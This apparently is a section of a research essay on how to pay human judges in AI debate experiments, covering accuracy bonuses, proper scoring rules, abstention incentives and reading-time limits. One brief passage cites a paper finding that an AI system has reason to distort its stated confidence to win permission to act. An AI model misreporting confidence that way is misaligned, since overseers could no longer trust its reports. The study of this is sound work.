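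Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested a bonus far larger than any debate researcher could afford. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that many people get wrong, and randomly assigned whole sessions to a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer. The larger bonus was worth about $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

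Some of the problems have an obvious answer that is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, but most people first think it costs 10. Other problems take more than reconsidering the first answer. Students had to decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds, or work out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test, where people tend to ignore how rare the disease is. A last set tested whether an irrelevant number would pull students' estimates towards it.

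The students with the larger bonus tried harder, spending 39% longer on each question, or about 72 extra seconds. Their accuracy on bat-and-ball problems rose by about 10 percentage points, from 38%, but it did not improve significantly on any of the other problems. For the abstract versions of the cancer and card problems, the data rule out a gain of more than about 4 percentage points. The 68 researchers and Harvard students whom Enke and colleagues asked to predict the results expected performance to improve by about 25% on average.

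The students also answered some questions with no bonus, and did about as well as students offered the small bonus. But they always answered the unpaid questions first, so this comparison isn't randomised. The high-stakes result is more reliable, and it shows that a bonus can raise effort but do little for accuracy.

### One payment structure against another

Some experimenters have kept the stakes roughly fixed and changed the rule for earning the money. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial schemes on Mechanical Turk and found that most made little difference. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. But with fourteen schemes, there is roughly an even chance that at least one will look significantly better than the control by luck alone. The performance bonuses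 were also only 3 cents on a 30-cent base. As Ho and colleagues point out, that may have been too little to motivate workers under any rule.

How high the threshold for a bonus is set seems to matter little, as long as workers think they can reach it. Ho and colleagues offered proofreaders $1 for finding 25%, 75% or 100% of the mistakes that others found. Compared with no bonus, proofreaders found 1.1 more mistakes with the 25% threshold and 1.2 more with the 75% threshold, although the first gain was only marginally significant. The 100% threshold produced no significant gain, perhaps because some workers gave up.

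How the researchers described the threshold made more difference. Each article had 20 mistakes, so 25% of them was five, yet workers told to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer than workers told to find 25% of an unknown total. People who aren't sure how much is enough may do extra to be safe instead of stopping at the threshold. A debate judge who knows that 12 correct verdicts out of 16 will earn a bonus is less able to stop early, because the judge can't be certain which verdicts were correct.

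The most detailed recent comparison of structures is by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They start from a simple calculation. Suppose a person can either accept an AI's answer or work out the answer alone. A correct answer earns *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working it out takes effort worth *λ*. If the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, the person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

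*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of working it out. If they would be right 80% of the time on their own, they should still accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time, because their own effort would raise their expected reward by slightly less than 1 penny. This is true even if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Larger stakes reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

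Holstein and colleagues tried to fix this by paying people for working things out themselves. They gave 180 people on Prolific five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. An AI suggested a label for each one, and participants either accepted it or chose their own label on a separate screen. Every scheme could pay at most £1.80:

| Payment scheme | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's label outright | Photographs completed |
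|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for any correct label | 64.3% | 50.5% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p if the participant chose the label | 63.2% | 13.0% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for choosing the label when the AI was unsure | 65.3% | 19.9% | 23.6 |

Both new schemes made people much less likely to accept the AI's label, but much of this independence was only apparent. With the uniform 3p bonus, participants chose to label the photograph themselves and then entered the AI's suggestion 45% of the time, compared with 17% under the ordinary scheme. Some said they did this to collect the bonus. When the bonus applied only if the AI was unsure, the figure was 32%, but this scheme made the task more mentally demanding and slowed people down.

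Holstein and colleagues report highly significant differences in accuracy, but that significance is doubtful. The differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary test would not find significant with 60 people in each group. Their much stronger result seems to come from how they weighted participants. The change in how often people accepted the AI's label is far too large for the weighting to matter. So the experiment gives good evidence that paying people for working independently changes what they appear to do, but weak evidence that it changes their accuracy.

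If a debate experimenter paid judges for asking questions, requesting further rounds or writing long explanations, the judges would probably do more of all three, just as the participants supplied more labels of "their own". But the experimenter wants accurate judgments, and an accuracy bonus at least pays for those.

Accuracy bonuses give people less reason to work when they can copy an AI that is usually right. If the AI is correct 98% of the time, a judge who checks every answer perfectly earns on average only 2% of the bonus more per task than one who copies the AI, or less than a penny on a 40-cent bonus. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that payment schemes based on accuracy become less effective at motivating effort as AI accuracy improves, and proposes audits to keep people working. Debate experiments mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter arranges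 for each side to be right equally often, so judges have no reliable side to copy.

### When extra effort can raise accuracy

A bonus can only improve accuracy if it makes people work harder and the extra effort helps. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive when people can do it better by trying harder. The idea comes from Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 papers on laboratory experiments. They found that performance pay tends to help on tasks where more effort improves results, such as memorising, clerical work and some kinds of problem-solving.

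For each of four tasks, Ho and colleagues tested whether the workers with no bonus who took longer did better work. They then compared the result with the effect of a $1 bonus.

| Task | Extra quality per additional minute | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading an article | 0.42 more mistakes found | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing 20 pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers | More correct answers than under any other scheme |
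| Copying out handwriting | No significant link | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant link | No significant effect at any of three thresholds |

The bonuses probably failed for different reasons in the two tasks. Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech got only 75.4% of the words right, but they couldn't make out most of the words they missed, and listening again didn't help.

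This pattern is suggestive, but four tasks are too few to settle much. The link between time and quality can also overstate what paying people to slow down would achieve, because slower workers may be more conscientious people who would do well anyway. On hard questions it can understate the effect, because people who are stuck take longer and still get the answer wrong.

The results from Nairobi show that more effort may barely improve accuracy even when nobody is close to a perfect score. Across the problems, an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. Enke and colleagues think the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more time doesn't easily provide. The bat-and-ball problem is an exception because anyone who checks the obvious answer can see that it's wrong.

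### Whether judging a debate responds to effort

Extra effort may make debate judges more accurate because the opposing debater should already have pointed out the right objection, so the judge only needs to read it and check whether the other side has answered it. A judge who skims past the decisive rebuttal would catch it on a second look. If debate works as intended, judging should therefore be more like the bat-and-ball problem, or even proofreading, than the cancer problem.

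The transcripts give some support to the idea that more effort could make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues attributed some of their judges' errors to inattention, as did Michael and colleagues, and more effort could have prevented such errors. The experiment by Ronzani and colleagues also suggests that people can judge unfamiliar claims better when they have a reason to try, even without searching for more information.

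Parrish and colleagues, however, found no significant link between the time judges spent and their accuracy. Rereading a debate also won't reveal the sentence that settles the question if neither debater quoted it. A judge with two plausible quotations and no access to the story may gain as little from extra effort as the workers transcribing accented speech, who had already heard everything there was to hear.

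Judges also vary in ability. Michael and colleagues found that the better half of their judges were each right in at least 90% of debates between humans, while the average was 84%, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. If the best judges were more skilled, recruiting people like them would make more sense than paying the others a bonus. But the best judges may also have cared most about the leaderboard, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

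Effort probably helps a lot up to one careful reading and not much after that. Judges who skip the rebuttals have plenty to gain from reading them, but rereading may add very little for those who are still unsure after reading everything. This would also explain why time and accuracy can be unrelated among judges who mostly do the reading.

If that is right, a bonus should achieve little with carefully chosen judges. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in only 3% to 6% of debates. Unless the researchers overlooked many careless errors, a bonus could have raised accuracy by roughly that much at most, since it could not improve verdicts that careless judges had already guessed correctly.

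Anonymous workers who judge one debate each could have much more room to improve. In the earlier example, guessing on 40% of verdicts lowered accuracy in debate from 85% to 71%, so a bonus that made everyone read properly would raise it by 14 points. An experiment with about 130 judges on each pay scheme would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. Detecting a rise from 88% to 91% among judges like those of Khan and colleagues would take about 1,600 verdicts per scheme, and more if each judge gave several.

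## Paying for stated confidence and for abstaining

Paying judges in proportion to their stated confidence rewards them for exaggerating it. Suppose a judge who reports being 80% sure earns 80 cents if the verdict is right and 20 cents if it is wrong. A judge who really is 80% sure then expects 68 cents from reporting 80% and 80 cents from reporting 100%. Anyone who leans even slightly towards one answer does best to claim certainty, so the reports don't show how confident judges are.

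A proper scoring rule solves this problem by taking more away for confident mistakes. Suppose a judge believes that the favoured answer is correct with probability *p*, but reports *x*. The rule pays *f*(*x*) if that answer is correct and *f*(1 − *x*) if it isn't, so the judge expects

*p* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(1 − *x*).

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) calls a rule proper if, whatever the judge believes, this expected payout is higher at *x* = *p* than at any other report.

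### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The quadratic rule deducts the square of the distance between the report and the truth. With a maximum payout of $1, it pays 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the favoured answer is correct and 1 − *x*² if it is wrong. Multiplying these by *p* and 1 − *p* and rearranging gives an expected payout of

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero if the judge is honest and takes money away otherwise. For a judge who is 80% sure, the payouts are:

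| Reported confidence | Payout if right | Payout if wrong | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ |
| 80% | 96¢ | 36¢ | 84¢ |
| 95% | 99.75¢ | 9.75¢ | about 82¢ |
| 100% | $1 | 0¢ | 80¢ |

Judges earn the most on average by reporting their true confidence, but only by a small margin. A judge who is 80% confident loses about 2 cents on average by reporting 95%, and a quarter of a cent by reporting 85%.

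The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. A judge who believes an answer is correct with probability *p* and reports *x* expects a payment of *p* × log *x* + (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *x*). The slope in *x* is proportional to *p*/*x* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which is positive when *x* is below *p*, negative when it is above, and zero when they are equal. So honest reporting maximizes the expected payment here too.

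The logarithmic rule penalizes exaggeration much more heavily than the quadratic rule. With logarithms to base 2, a judge who is 80% sure expects to score −0.72 points by reporting 80%, −0.92 by reporting 95% and −1 by reporting 50%. Exaggerating to 95% therefore loses nearly three quarters of the expected gain from reporting 80% instead of 50%, compared with a quarter under the quadratic rule. A judge who reports 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points.

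The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite fine on a judge who gives the correct answer zero probability, so an experimenter who uses it to set payments has to limit the reports judges can make. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by using a logarithmic score, with a turn penalty, only to rank judges on a leaderboard. Their judges were fairly well calibrated in debates (their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right), but overconfident when they claimed to be nearly sure.

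Many other rules are proper. Neyman and colleagues show that a smooth rule is proper if *f* is increasing and *p* × *f*′(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × *f*′(1 − *p*) for every *p*. An experimenter can therefore choose almost any increasing payout for reports above 50% and then calculate the payouts below 50%. Adding a fixed sum to every payout, or multiplying every payout by the same positive number, also keeps a rule proper. This leaves plenty of room to choose a rule for other reasons, such as whether judges understand it.

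The small cost of exaggeration matters if judges have any other reason to sound sure. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses an AI system that reports its confidence to someone who both pays for accuracy and uses the report to decide whether to let the system act. Even under a proper scoring rule, the system has a reason to distort its report to get permission. Human judges are in a similar position if they suspect that the experimenter prefers to rehire people who sound decisive.

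Suppose a judge paid by the $1 quadratic rule thinks that each extra ten points of stated confidence is worth 2 cents in future work. The judge then maximises 0.2*x* − (*x* − *p*)² dollars by stating a confidence *x* ten points above their true belief *p*, so an honest 80% becomes 90%. An experimenter can strengthen the rule by raising the stakes, but it's probably cheaper to tell judges that their confidence won't affect whether they get more work, and to keep to that.

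### Honest reports and careful reading

Paying judges to report honestly is different from paying them to read carefully. A judge who hasn't read the debate can honestly report 50% and collect 75 cents under the quadratic rule above. If the judge reads until 80% sure, the expected payout rises to 84 cents, a gain of 9 cents. With a $1 accuracy bonus, the same reading would raise the expected payout from 50 cents to 80, a gain of 30 cents, and the experimenter would pay slightly less.

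The quadratic rule is especially weak at the start, when the judge has the most to learn:

| Judge's confidence rises from | Gain under the quadratic rule | Gain under a $1 accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1¢ | 10¢ |
| 60% to 70% | 3¢ | 10¢ |
| 70% to 80% | 5¢ | 10¢ |
| 80% to 90% | 7¢ | 10¢ |
| 90% to 100% | 9¢ | 10¢ |

No rule that treats the two answers alike and keeps every payout between zero and $1 can beat the accuracy bonus on this measure. As an honest judge's confidence *p* rises, the expected payout rises at the rate *f*(*p*) − *f*(1 − *p*), the difference between what the judge gets for being right and for being wrong. (Changing the report to match has no further effect, because an honest report already maximizes the expected payout.) The difference can't exceed $1, so going from 50% to 80% can't raise the expected payout by more than 30 cents. The accuracy bonus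 keeps the difference at $1 throughout. Under the quadratic rule it starts at zero, since a judge who reports 50% gets 75 cents either way.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) reaches this conclusion in a more general setting. If people choose only whether to make an effort, and payouts have fixed limits, the best rule for motivating them is V-shaped. The expected payout is lowest for someone who has learned nothing and rises in a straight line as the person becomes surer of either answer. With two equally likely answers, as in a debate, this rule is the ordinary accuracy bonus. The paper also finds that the quadratic rule can fall far short of the best one. If reading a confusing debate would raise a judge's confidence only from 50% to 55%, the judge's expected payout would rise by a quarter of a cent under the quadratic rule and by 5 cents under the accuracy bonus.

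Raising the payouts is expensive. With a maximum of $3.33, the quadratic rule would also pay 30 cents more for going from 50% to 80%, but a judge who reported 50% without reading would collect $2.50. The experimenter could instead rescale the rule so that reporting 50% earns nothing and being certain and right earns $1. The gain would then be 36 cents, more than under the accuracy bonus, but a judge who was certain and wrong would owe $3.

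A logarithmic rule with fixed limits is even less effective. If judges can report only between 5% and 95%, and the experimenter scales the payouts to run from zero to $1, a judge who moves from 50% to 80% earns 6.5 cents more. Most of the available money rewards moving from 80% to 95%.

The accuracy bonus stops rewarding judges for learning once nothing they are likely to learn would change the verdict. Suppose a judge is 80% sure, and rereading the last round would leave them either 70% or 90% sure, with equal chances. The judge will pick the same answer in both cases and expects 80 cents with or without rereading. Under the quadratic rule, the judge expects 84 cents without rereading. With rereading, they expect 79 cents at 70% and 91 cents at 90%, an average of 85, so rereading is worth 1 cent. The rereading would be of some use to an overseer who wants to know whether a verdict deserves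 70% or 90% confidence.

Neyman and colleagues study this kind of gradual learning with a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability. A forecaster must state how likely the coin is to land heads tomorrow, and can flip it as many times as he or she likes today at a cost of *c* per flip. Every proper rule makes the forecaster report honestly at the end, but some give a better reason to keep flipping. If *R*(*p*) is the expected payout for an honest forecaster whose belief is *p*, the value of another flip after *n* flips is about

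*p*(1 − *p*) × *R*″(*p*) / (2*n*²).

The forecaster stops when this falls below *c*. The second derivative *R*″ measures how sharply the payout curves upwards, which matters because another flip may move the belief up or down. If *R* were a straight line, the gains and losses would cancel out and the flip would be worth nothing.

From this, Neyman and colleagues work out how large the forecaster's average error will be when flips are cheap. It is proportional to the fourth root of *c* and to what they call the incentivization index,

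∫₀¹ [*x*(1 − *x*) / *R*″(*x*)]^(1/4) d*x*,

where a lower index is better. To compare rules fairly, they adjust them so that a forecaster who never flips expects nothing and all rules pay the same on average to a forecaster who knows the coin perfectly. Evaluating the formula gives an index of about 0.253 for the best possible rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule and 0.279 for the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic rule to the best one would therefore cut the average error by only about 10%. Because of the fourth root, making all the payouts 16 times as large would cut it by half.

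The two analyses give different advice because they concern different decisions. A debate judge deciding whether to read at all faces a choice like the one in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, while a judge who has read everything and is deciding whether to ask another question is more like the forecaster. Judges in debate experiments have little time, and the evidence in the last section suggested that the first careful reading brings most of the benefit. The accuracy bonus is therefore probably the better incentive for them to work.

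An experimenter can also pay for both the verdict and the stated confidence. If a judge earns 80 cents for a correct verdict plus up to 20 cents under the quadratic rule, honesty maximises the expected value of each part and therefore of the total. An honest judge whose confidence rises from 50% to 80% now earns 25.8 cents more on average. But a judge who is 80% confident and reports 95% loses less than half a cent on average, which few people will notice unless someone tells them that honest reporting pays best.

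Paying judges for stated confidence can give them a reason to do badly on purpose if the experimenter asks about their overall performance instead of a particular answer. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes experiments in which people take a test and then earn a bonus for correctly guessing their rank. Someone who doesn't expect to come top may do better by deliberately failing the test and predicting last place. A debate experimenter who paid judges to guess their final score or rank would create the same incentive, especially if that payment were large compared with the accuracy bonus.

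### Whether judges understand the formula

These schemes work only if judges understand what they are being paid for. Khan and colleagues tried a quadratic score during training, but judges found it confusing. Many thought that stating maximum confidence always earned the best score, so the researchers removed it. The judges received a flat hourly wage, so misunderstanding the score didn't cost them any money.

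Judges who try both honest reporting and exaggeration in a short practice session may well conclude that exaggerating works. Under the $1 quadratic rule, a judge who is 80% sure but always claims certainty earns 4 cents more than an honest judge on each correct verdict and 36 cents less on each wrong one. Exaggerating therefore earns less on average, but over ten verdicts the exaggerating judge does at least as well as the honest one about 38% of the time, by making at most one mistake.

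After the score was removed, the judges still had to state their confidence in 5% steps, and their answers were well calibrated, more so in debate than in consultancy. So at least some people will report sensible probabilities without a formula to reward them. But these judges were vetted workers with a long-term job. The interface also prevented them from claiming more than 95% or exactly 50%, which ruled out the worst exaggerations and made them pick a side.

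Economists have compared paid and unpaid reports more directly. They often use known probabilities, such as the chance that a die shows an even number, so they can check each report against the truth. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) tested two methods of paying for honest reports against simply asking people what they believed.

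One of the methods was the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. For example, if the quadratic rule would pay 84 cents, the participant gets an 84% chance of winning $1. It does this because an ordinary scoring rule guarantees honesty only for people who care about their average payout and don't mind risk. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the binarized rule doesn't need this assumption. There are only two possible outcomes, so even someone who dislikes risk wants the best chance of winning.

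Risk aversion can considerably change the confidence a judge reports. Suppose a judge's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payout, so that a certain 25 cents is as good as an even chance of $1. Under the $1 quadratic rule, this judge does best to report 74% when 80% sure, since moving towards 50% reduces the difference between the two payouts. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) found that correcting for risk aversion brought the probabilities people reported for alternative outcomes under scoring rules closer to adding up to 100%.

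The other method Banko-Ferran and colleagues tested is named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A participant states the percentage chance that a statement is true, and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number drawn is higher than their stated chance, the participant gets a lottery ticket with that number as its percentage chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize if the statement is true. Participants who understate their confidence may get a ticket with a lower chance of winning than they think the statement has of being true, and those who overstate it may miss a ticket with a higher chance.

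The binarized scoring rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method both took participants longer and demanded more effort than unpaid reporting, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized scoring rule produced systematically larger errors than unpaid reporting. BDM also made reports less accurate, though by less. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities did better with BDM, but not with the binarized scoring rule. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found BDM harder often put in more effort and became more accurate.

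This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pay debate judges by a formula. If people struggle to report the probability of a die roll under these rules, they are unlikely to do better when they also have to weigh two arguments about a story. But the comparison can't show whether payment would make judges read more, because a question about a die requires little reading or investigation.

*Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), an earlier experiment, is more informative on that point. It randomly assigned 470 Mechanical Turk workers to a flat 20 cents per belief or to one of the same two payment methods, which paid an average of 24 to 27 cents. Besides reporting known probabilities, participants said how likely various political and historical statements were to be true and how well other people would do on them.

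For the known probabilities, average accuracy was about the same under all three schemes, although less educated participants were more accurate with the complex payments. For the factual statements and the guesses about other people, workers were most likely to answer exactly 50% on the flat fee and least likely under the binarized scoring rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that the payments made people think long enough to form an opinion. A judge who answers 50% out of laziness is much like one who hasn't read the debate, so this is some evidence that paying for confidence can increase effort. An accuracy bonus might have had the same effect with much less explanation.

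Laboratory results are not much more favourable, even though experimenters there can explain the rules at length. Trautmann and van de Kuilen tested five incentivised methods in a simple two-player game and found that none produced more accurate reports than asking without payment. The paid reports did better predict how the participants themselves then played. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) cites two further comparisons. Unpaid reports did as well as the quadratic rule in one and better in the other.

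People paid by a formula can report confidence close to their actual accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered ten questions and could earn up to $3 under a scheme that rewarded honest confidence. Only those who passed a comprehension check took part. Participants in the main analysis were right 66% of the time and reported an average confidence of 70%. The study had no unpaid comparison group, so it is hard to know whether the payment helped or whether the comprehension check had removed the people who would have been confused.

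An experimenter who wants to use a proper scoring rule can leave out the mathematics and tell judges that they will earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Detailed information about the payoffs can pull reports towards 50%, even when people know the right probability. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) uses the term "intimidation method" for telling people that honesty pays best without making them work through the payments, and describes a study in which this led to more accurate reports than proper scoring did. With a proper scoring rule, the statement is also true, at least for people who don't mind risk. The formula can go on a separate page for anyone who wants to check it.

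Debate judges often report a probability after every round, and paying for each report may also lead them to hedge. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* found that people who dislike risk may vary their answers to reduce their risk when they are paid for three successive reports. A judge could enter 80% in one round and 60% in the next without changing their mind. Paying for only one report, from a round picked at random after the debate, removes most of the reason to hedge.

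The response scale can also matter. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that an uninformative default affects people's reports even under sound incentives, in settings ranging from laboratory tasks to sports betting. If debate judges start from a slider set at 50% and consultancy judges type a number into an empty box, the response format alone may make their stated confidence differ.

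For most debate experiments, I expect the best scheme is to pay judges a bonus for accuracy, ask how confident they are without paying for the answer, and clearly ask them to be honest.

That costs less, takes a minute to explain and gives judges a stronger reason to read. A scoring rule is more useful when the probabilities are the main result and the judges will state enough of them to learn how the rule works.

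### When a judge should abstain

Experimenters can find out which verdicts to trust by asking judges for a probability or by letting them abstain. The option to abstain is easier to explain and closer to what an overseer might do in practice, such as passing a difficult case to someone else.

Suppose that abstaining pays nothing, a correct verdict earns *B* and a wrong one costs *L*. A judge who is right with probability *p* expects *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering, which is more than zero only if

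*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

With an ordinary accuracy bonus, mistakes cost nothing (*L* is zero), so judges should always answer. If a mistake costs as much as a correct verdict earns, the threshold is 50%, which still gives a judge choosing between two answers no reason to abstain. To make judges abstain unless they are at least 75% sure, a mistake has to cost three times as much as a correct verdict earns, and for a threshold of 95%, 19 times as much.

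To avoid such heavy fines, the experimenter can pay a sum *A* for abstaining, which changes the threshold to (*A* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*). Paying 30 cents for abstaining, 40 cents for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one gives a threshold of 75%.

But this also pays judges who don't read. A judge who abstains on every question earns 30 cents each time, while one who reads until 80% sure and then answers earns 32 cents on average. Careful reading therefore adds 2 cents per question, compared with 12 under a plain 40-cent accuracy bonus. A higher payment for abstaining gives judges less reason to resolve their doubts.

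### Raising the threshold from 60% to 75%

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested abstention in a follow-up to their single-turn experiment. They hired 32 freelancers through Upwork for a pilot and kept the better-performing half as judges. The judges could search the story, this time for up to five minutes per judgement, and they always saw the writers' quotations. For some questions they also saw written arguments for both answers. They gave one judgement after the opening arguments and another after a round of counter-arguments.

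Judges answered with a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and each side had three levels of confidence. After the pilot, the researchers asked why people so rarely abstained. Several judges said they didn't like to appear indecisive, or thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The main experiment began with one set of bonuses, and when judges continued to express more confidence than expected, the researchers changed them:

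| Judge's response | Original bonus if right | Original bonus if wrong | Revised bonus if right | Revised bonus if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 15¢ | 15¢ | 20¢ | 20¢ |
| Slightly confident | 30¢ | −5¢ | 35¢ | −17¢ |
| Moderately confident | 45¢ | −30¢ | 40¢ | −33¢ |
| Completely confident | 60¢ | −60¢ | 45¢ | −55¢ |

Parrish and colleagues intended the original bonuses to make judges abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and the revised bonuses to raise that threshold to 75%. They chose these figures by comparing strategies at accuracy levels five percentage points apart. The exact break-even points are slightly lower, at about 57% and 71%. Stating complete confidence becomes the best choice above 67% under the original bonuses and 81% under the revised ones, compared with intended figures of 70% and 85%.

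The revised bonuses penalized guessing much more. A judge with no idea of the answer who chose "slightly confident" instead of abstaining gave up an average of 2.5 cents under the original scheme and 11 cents under the revised one. But the revision reduced the reward for careful reading. For a judge who picked the best response at each level of confidence, going from 50% to 80% sure was worth 21 cents under the original scheme and about 5 cents under the revised one.

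Judges certainly abstained more after the change. These are the results for their first judgements:

| What judges saw with the story | Bonuses | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Original | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 4.4 |
| Quotations | Revised | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 4.6 |
| Quotations and arguments | Original | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 3.6 |
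| Quotations and arguments | Revised | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 4.5 |

With the arguments, abstentions almost quadrupled and wrong answers fell by about a third. Accuracy on the questions judges answered rose from 78% to 82%, but Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the bonuses on this measure. After the counter-arguments, abstentions similarly rose from 7.1% to 22.0%, and the ratio of right to wrong answers rose from 3.5 to 4.9.

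The drop in right and wrong answers roughly indicates which verdicts judges withheld. With the arguments, correct answers fell by 12.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 7.1. If the questions were equally hard before and after the change, judges would have been right on about 63% of the extra questions they skipped. That is above the original threshold of 57% and below the revised one of 71%, so these are the verdicts that well-informed judges should have stopped giving.

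Without the arguments, the same calculation gives 77%, which means judges skipped many questions they should have answered. The experiment had at most 16 judges, so neither figure is precise.

It isn't clear how much of the change was due to the money. The researchers switched all the judges to the new bonuses partway through instead of randomly assigning them to one of the two sets, so the judges had also had more practice by then. When the researchers announced the new payments, they also reminded judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, explained that deciding when to abstain was an important part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often.

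Given what judges had said in the survey, these messages may have mattered more than the bonuses. A judge who answers to avoid looking indecisive may start abstaining after learning that the experimenter wants people to, even if the payments stay the same. An experimenter could separate the two effects by randomly assigning judges to receive only the new instructions, only the new bonuses, or both.

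Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when judges have little reason to abstain. The arguments seemed to lower accuracy slightly under the original bonuses but not under the revised ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Comparing procedures when judges can abstain

When judges can abstain, accuracy on the answered questions is a poor way to compare debate with other procedures, because judges could reach nearly 100% by answering only the easiest questions. Counting every abstention as a mistake is no better, because it treats a judge who admits to being unsure the same as one who confidently picks the wrong answer.

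A fairer measure weights each outcome by how much it would help or harm an overseer. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct verdict does good, the experimenter can add one point for each correct answer, subtract three for each wrong one and give nothing for abstaining. On this measure, judges who saw arguments scored 11.6 points per hundred questions under the original bonuses and 20.7 under the revised ones. Those who saw only quotations went from 23.5 to 22.2. The extra abstentions therefore helped the judges who saw arguments but slightly lowered the score of those who saw only quotations, even though both groups made fewer mistakes.

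An experimenter who has asked for probabilities can also choose the threshold afterwards, by setting aside every verdict below a certain confidence. Khan and colleagues did this and found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold they tried. The experimenter doesn't have to pay judges to abstain, and readers who disagree about how serious mistakes are can use the same data. But the method relies on judges' stated confidence being a reasonable guide to which of their verdicts are wrong.

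## Limiting how much judges read and how long they take

Experimenters pay for judges' reading time as well as their verdicts. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, according to a review of reading studies by Marc Brysbaert (2019) that Liu and colleagues cite. Khan and colleagues allowed transcripts of up to 900 words, which would take about 3.8 minutes to read at that speed. At the $35 an hour they paid judges, that reading time costs about $2.20.

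| What the judge reads | Words | Reading time | Cost at $35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six speeches of 100 words | 600 | 2.5 minutes | $1.47 |
| The longest transcript Khan and colleagues allowed | 900 | 3.8 minutes | $2.20 |
| An average session in the study by Michael and colleagues | 1,000 | 4.2 minutes | $2.45 |
| Six speeches of 325 words | 1,950 | 8.2 minutes | $4.78 |
| A typical QuALITY story | 5,000 | 21 minutes | $12.25 |

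Most debates in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues were probably closer to 600 words than 900. The researchers asked the AI debaters for about 100 words a speech and rejected any under 70 or over 150, and GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed near the target.

Reading takes up less than half of judges' time. They spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or more than nine minutes each. Besides reading, they had to think, write an explanation and, in the interactive sessions, wait 30 to 60 seconds for the AI to produce each new round. Halving the length of the transcript would therefore save much less than half the wages.

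An experimenter can limit judges' work by capping the length of the speeches, setting a time limit, or charging judges for each extra round. A word cap gives every judge the same amount of text, and the debaters decide what to leave out. If there is a time limit instead, judges choose what to skip, and slow readers miss the most. In 90 seconds, someone who reads 150 words a minute gets through 225 words, while someone who reads 300 gets through 450. Charging for extra rounds lets judges spend little time on easy questions and more on hard ones, if they can tell which are which.

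### Capping the speeches

In their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues limited each argument to 500 characters so that judges could finish reading before time ran out. Two arguments of that length take about 40 seconds to read. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters to stay within 100 words a turn to keep the judges' attention. Michael and colleagues chose a limit of 750 characters after a pilot in which debaters didn't always use the full length of a longer limit and sometimes struggled to make a coherent argument within a shorter one.

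The length of speeches seems to affect judges' accuracy less than one might expect. Khan and colleagues ran a trial with 32 questions and 578 judgements that compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. Judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the series of experiments that included this trial, so more than tripling the text changed accuracy by at most six points. The extra reading time alone would have added about $3.40 to the cost of each verdict.

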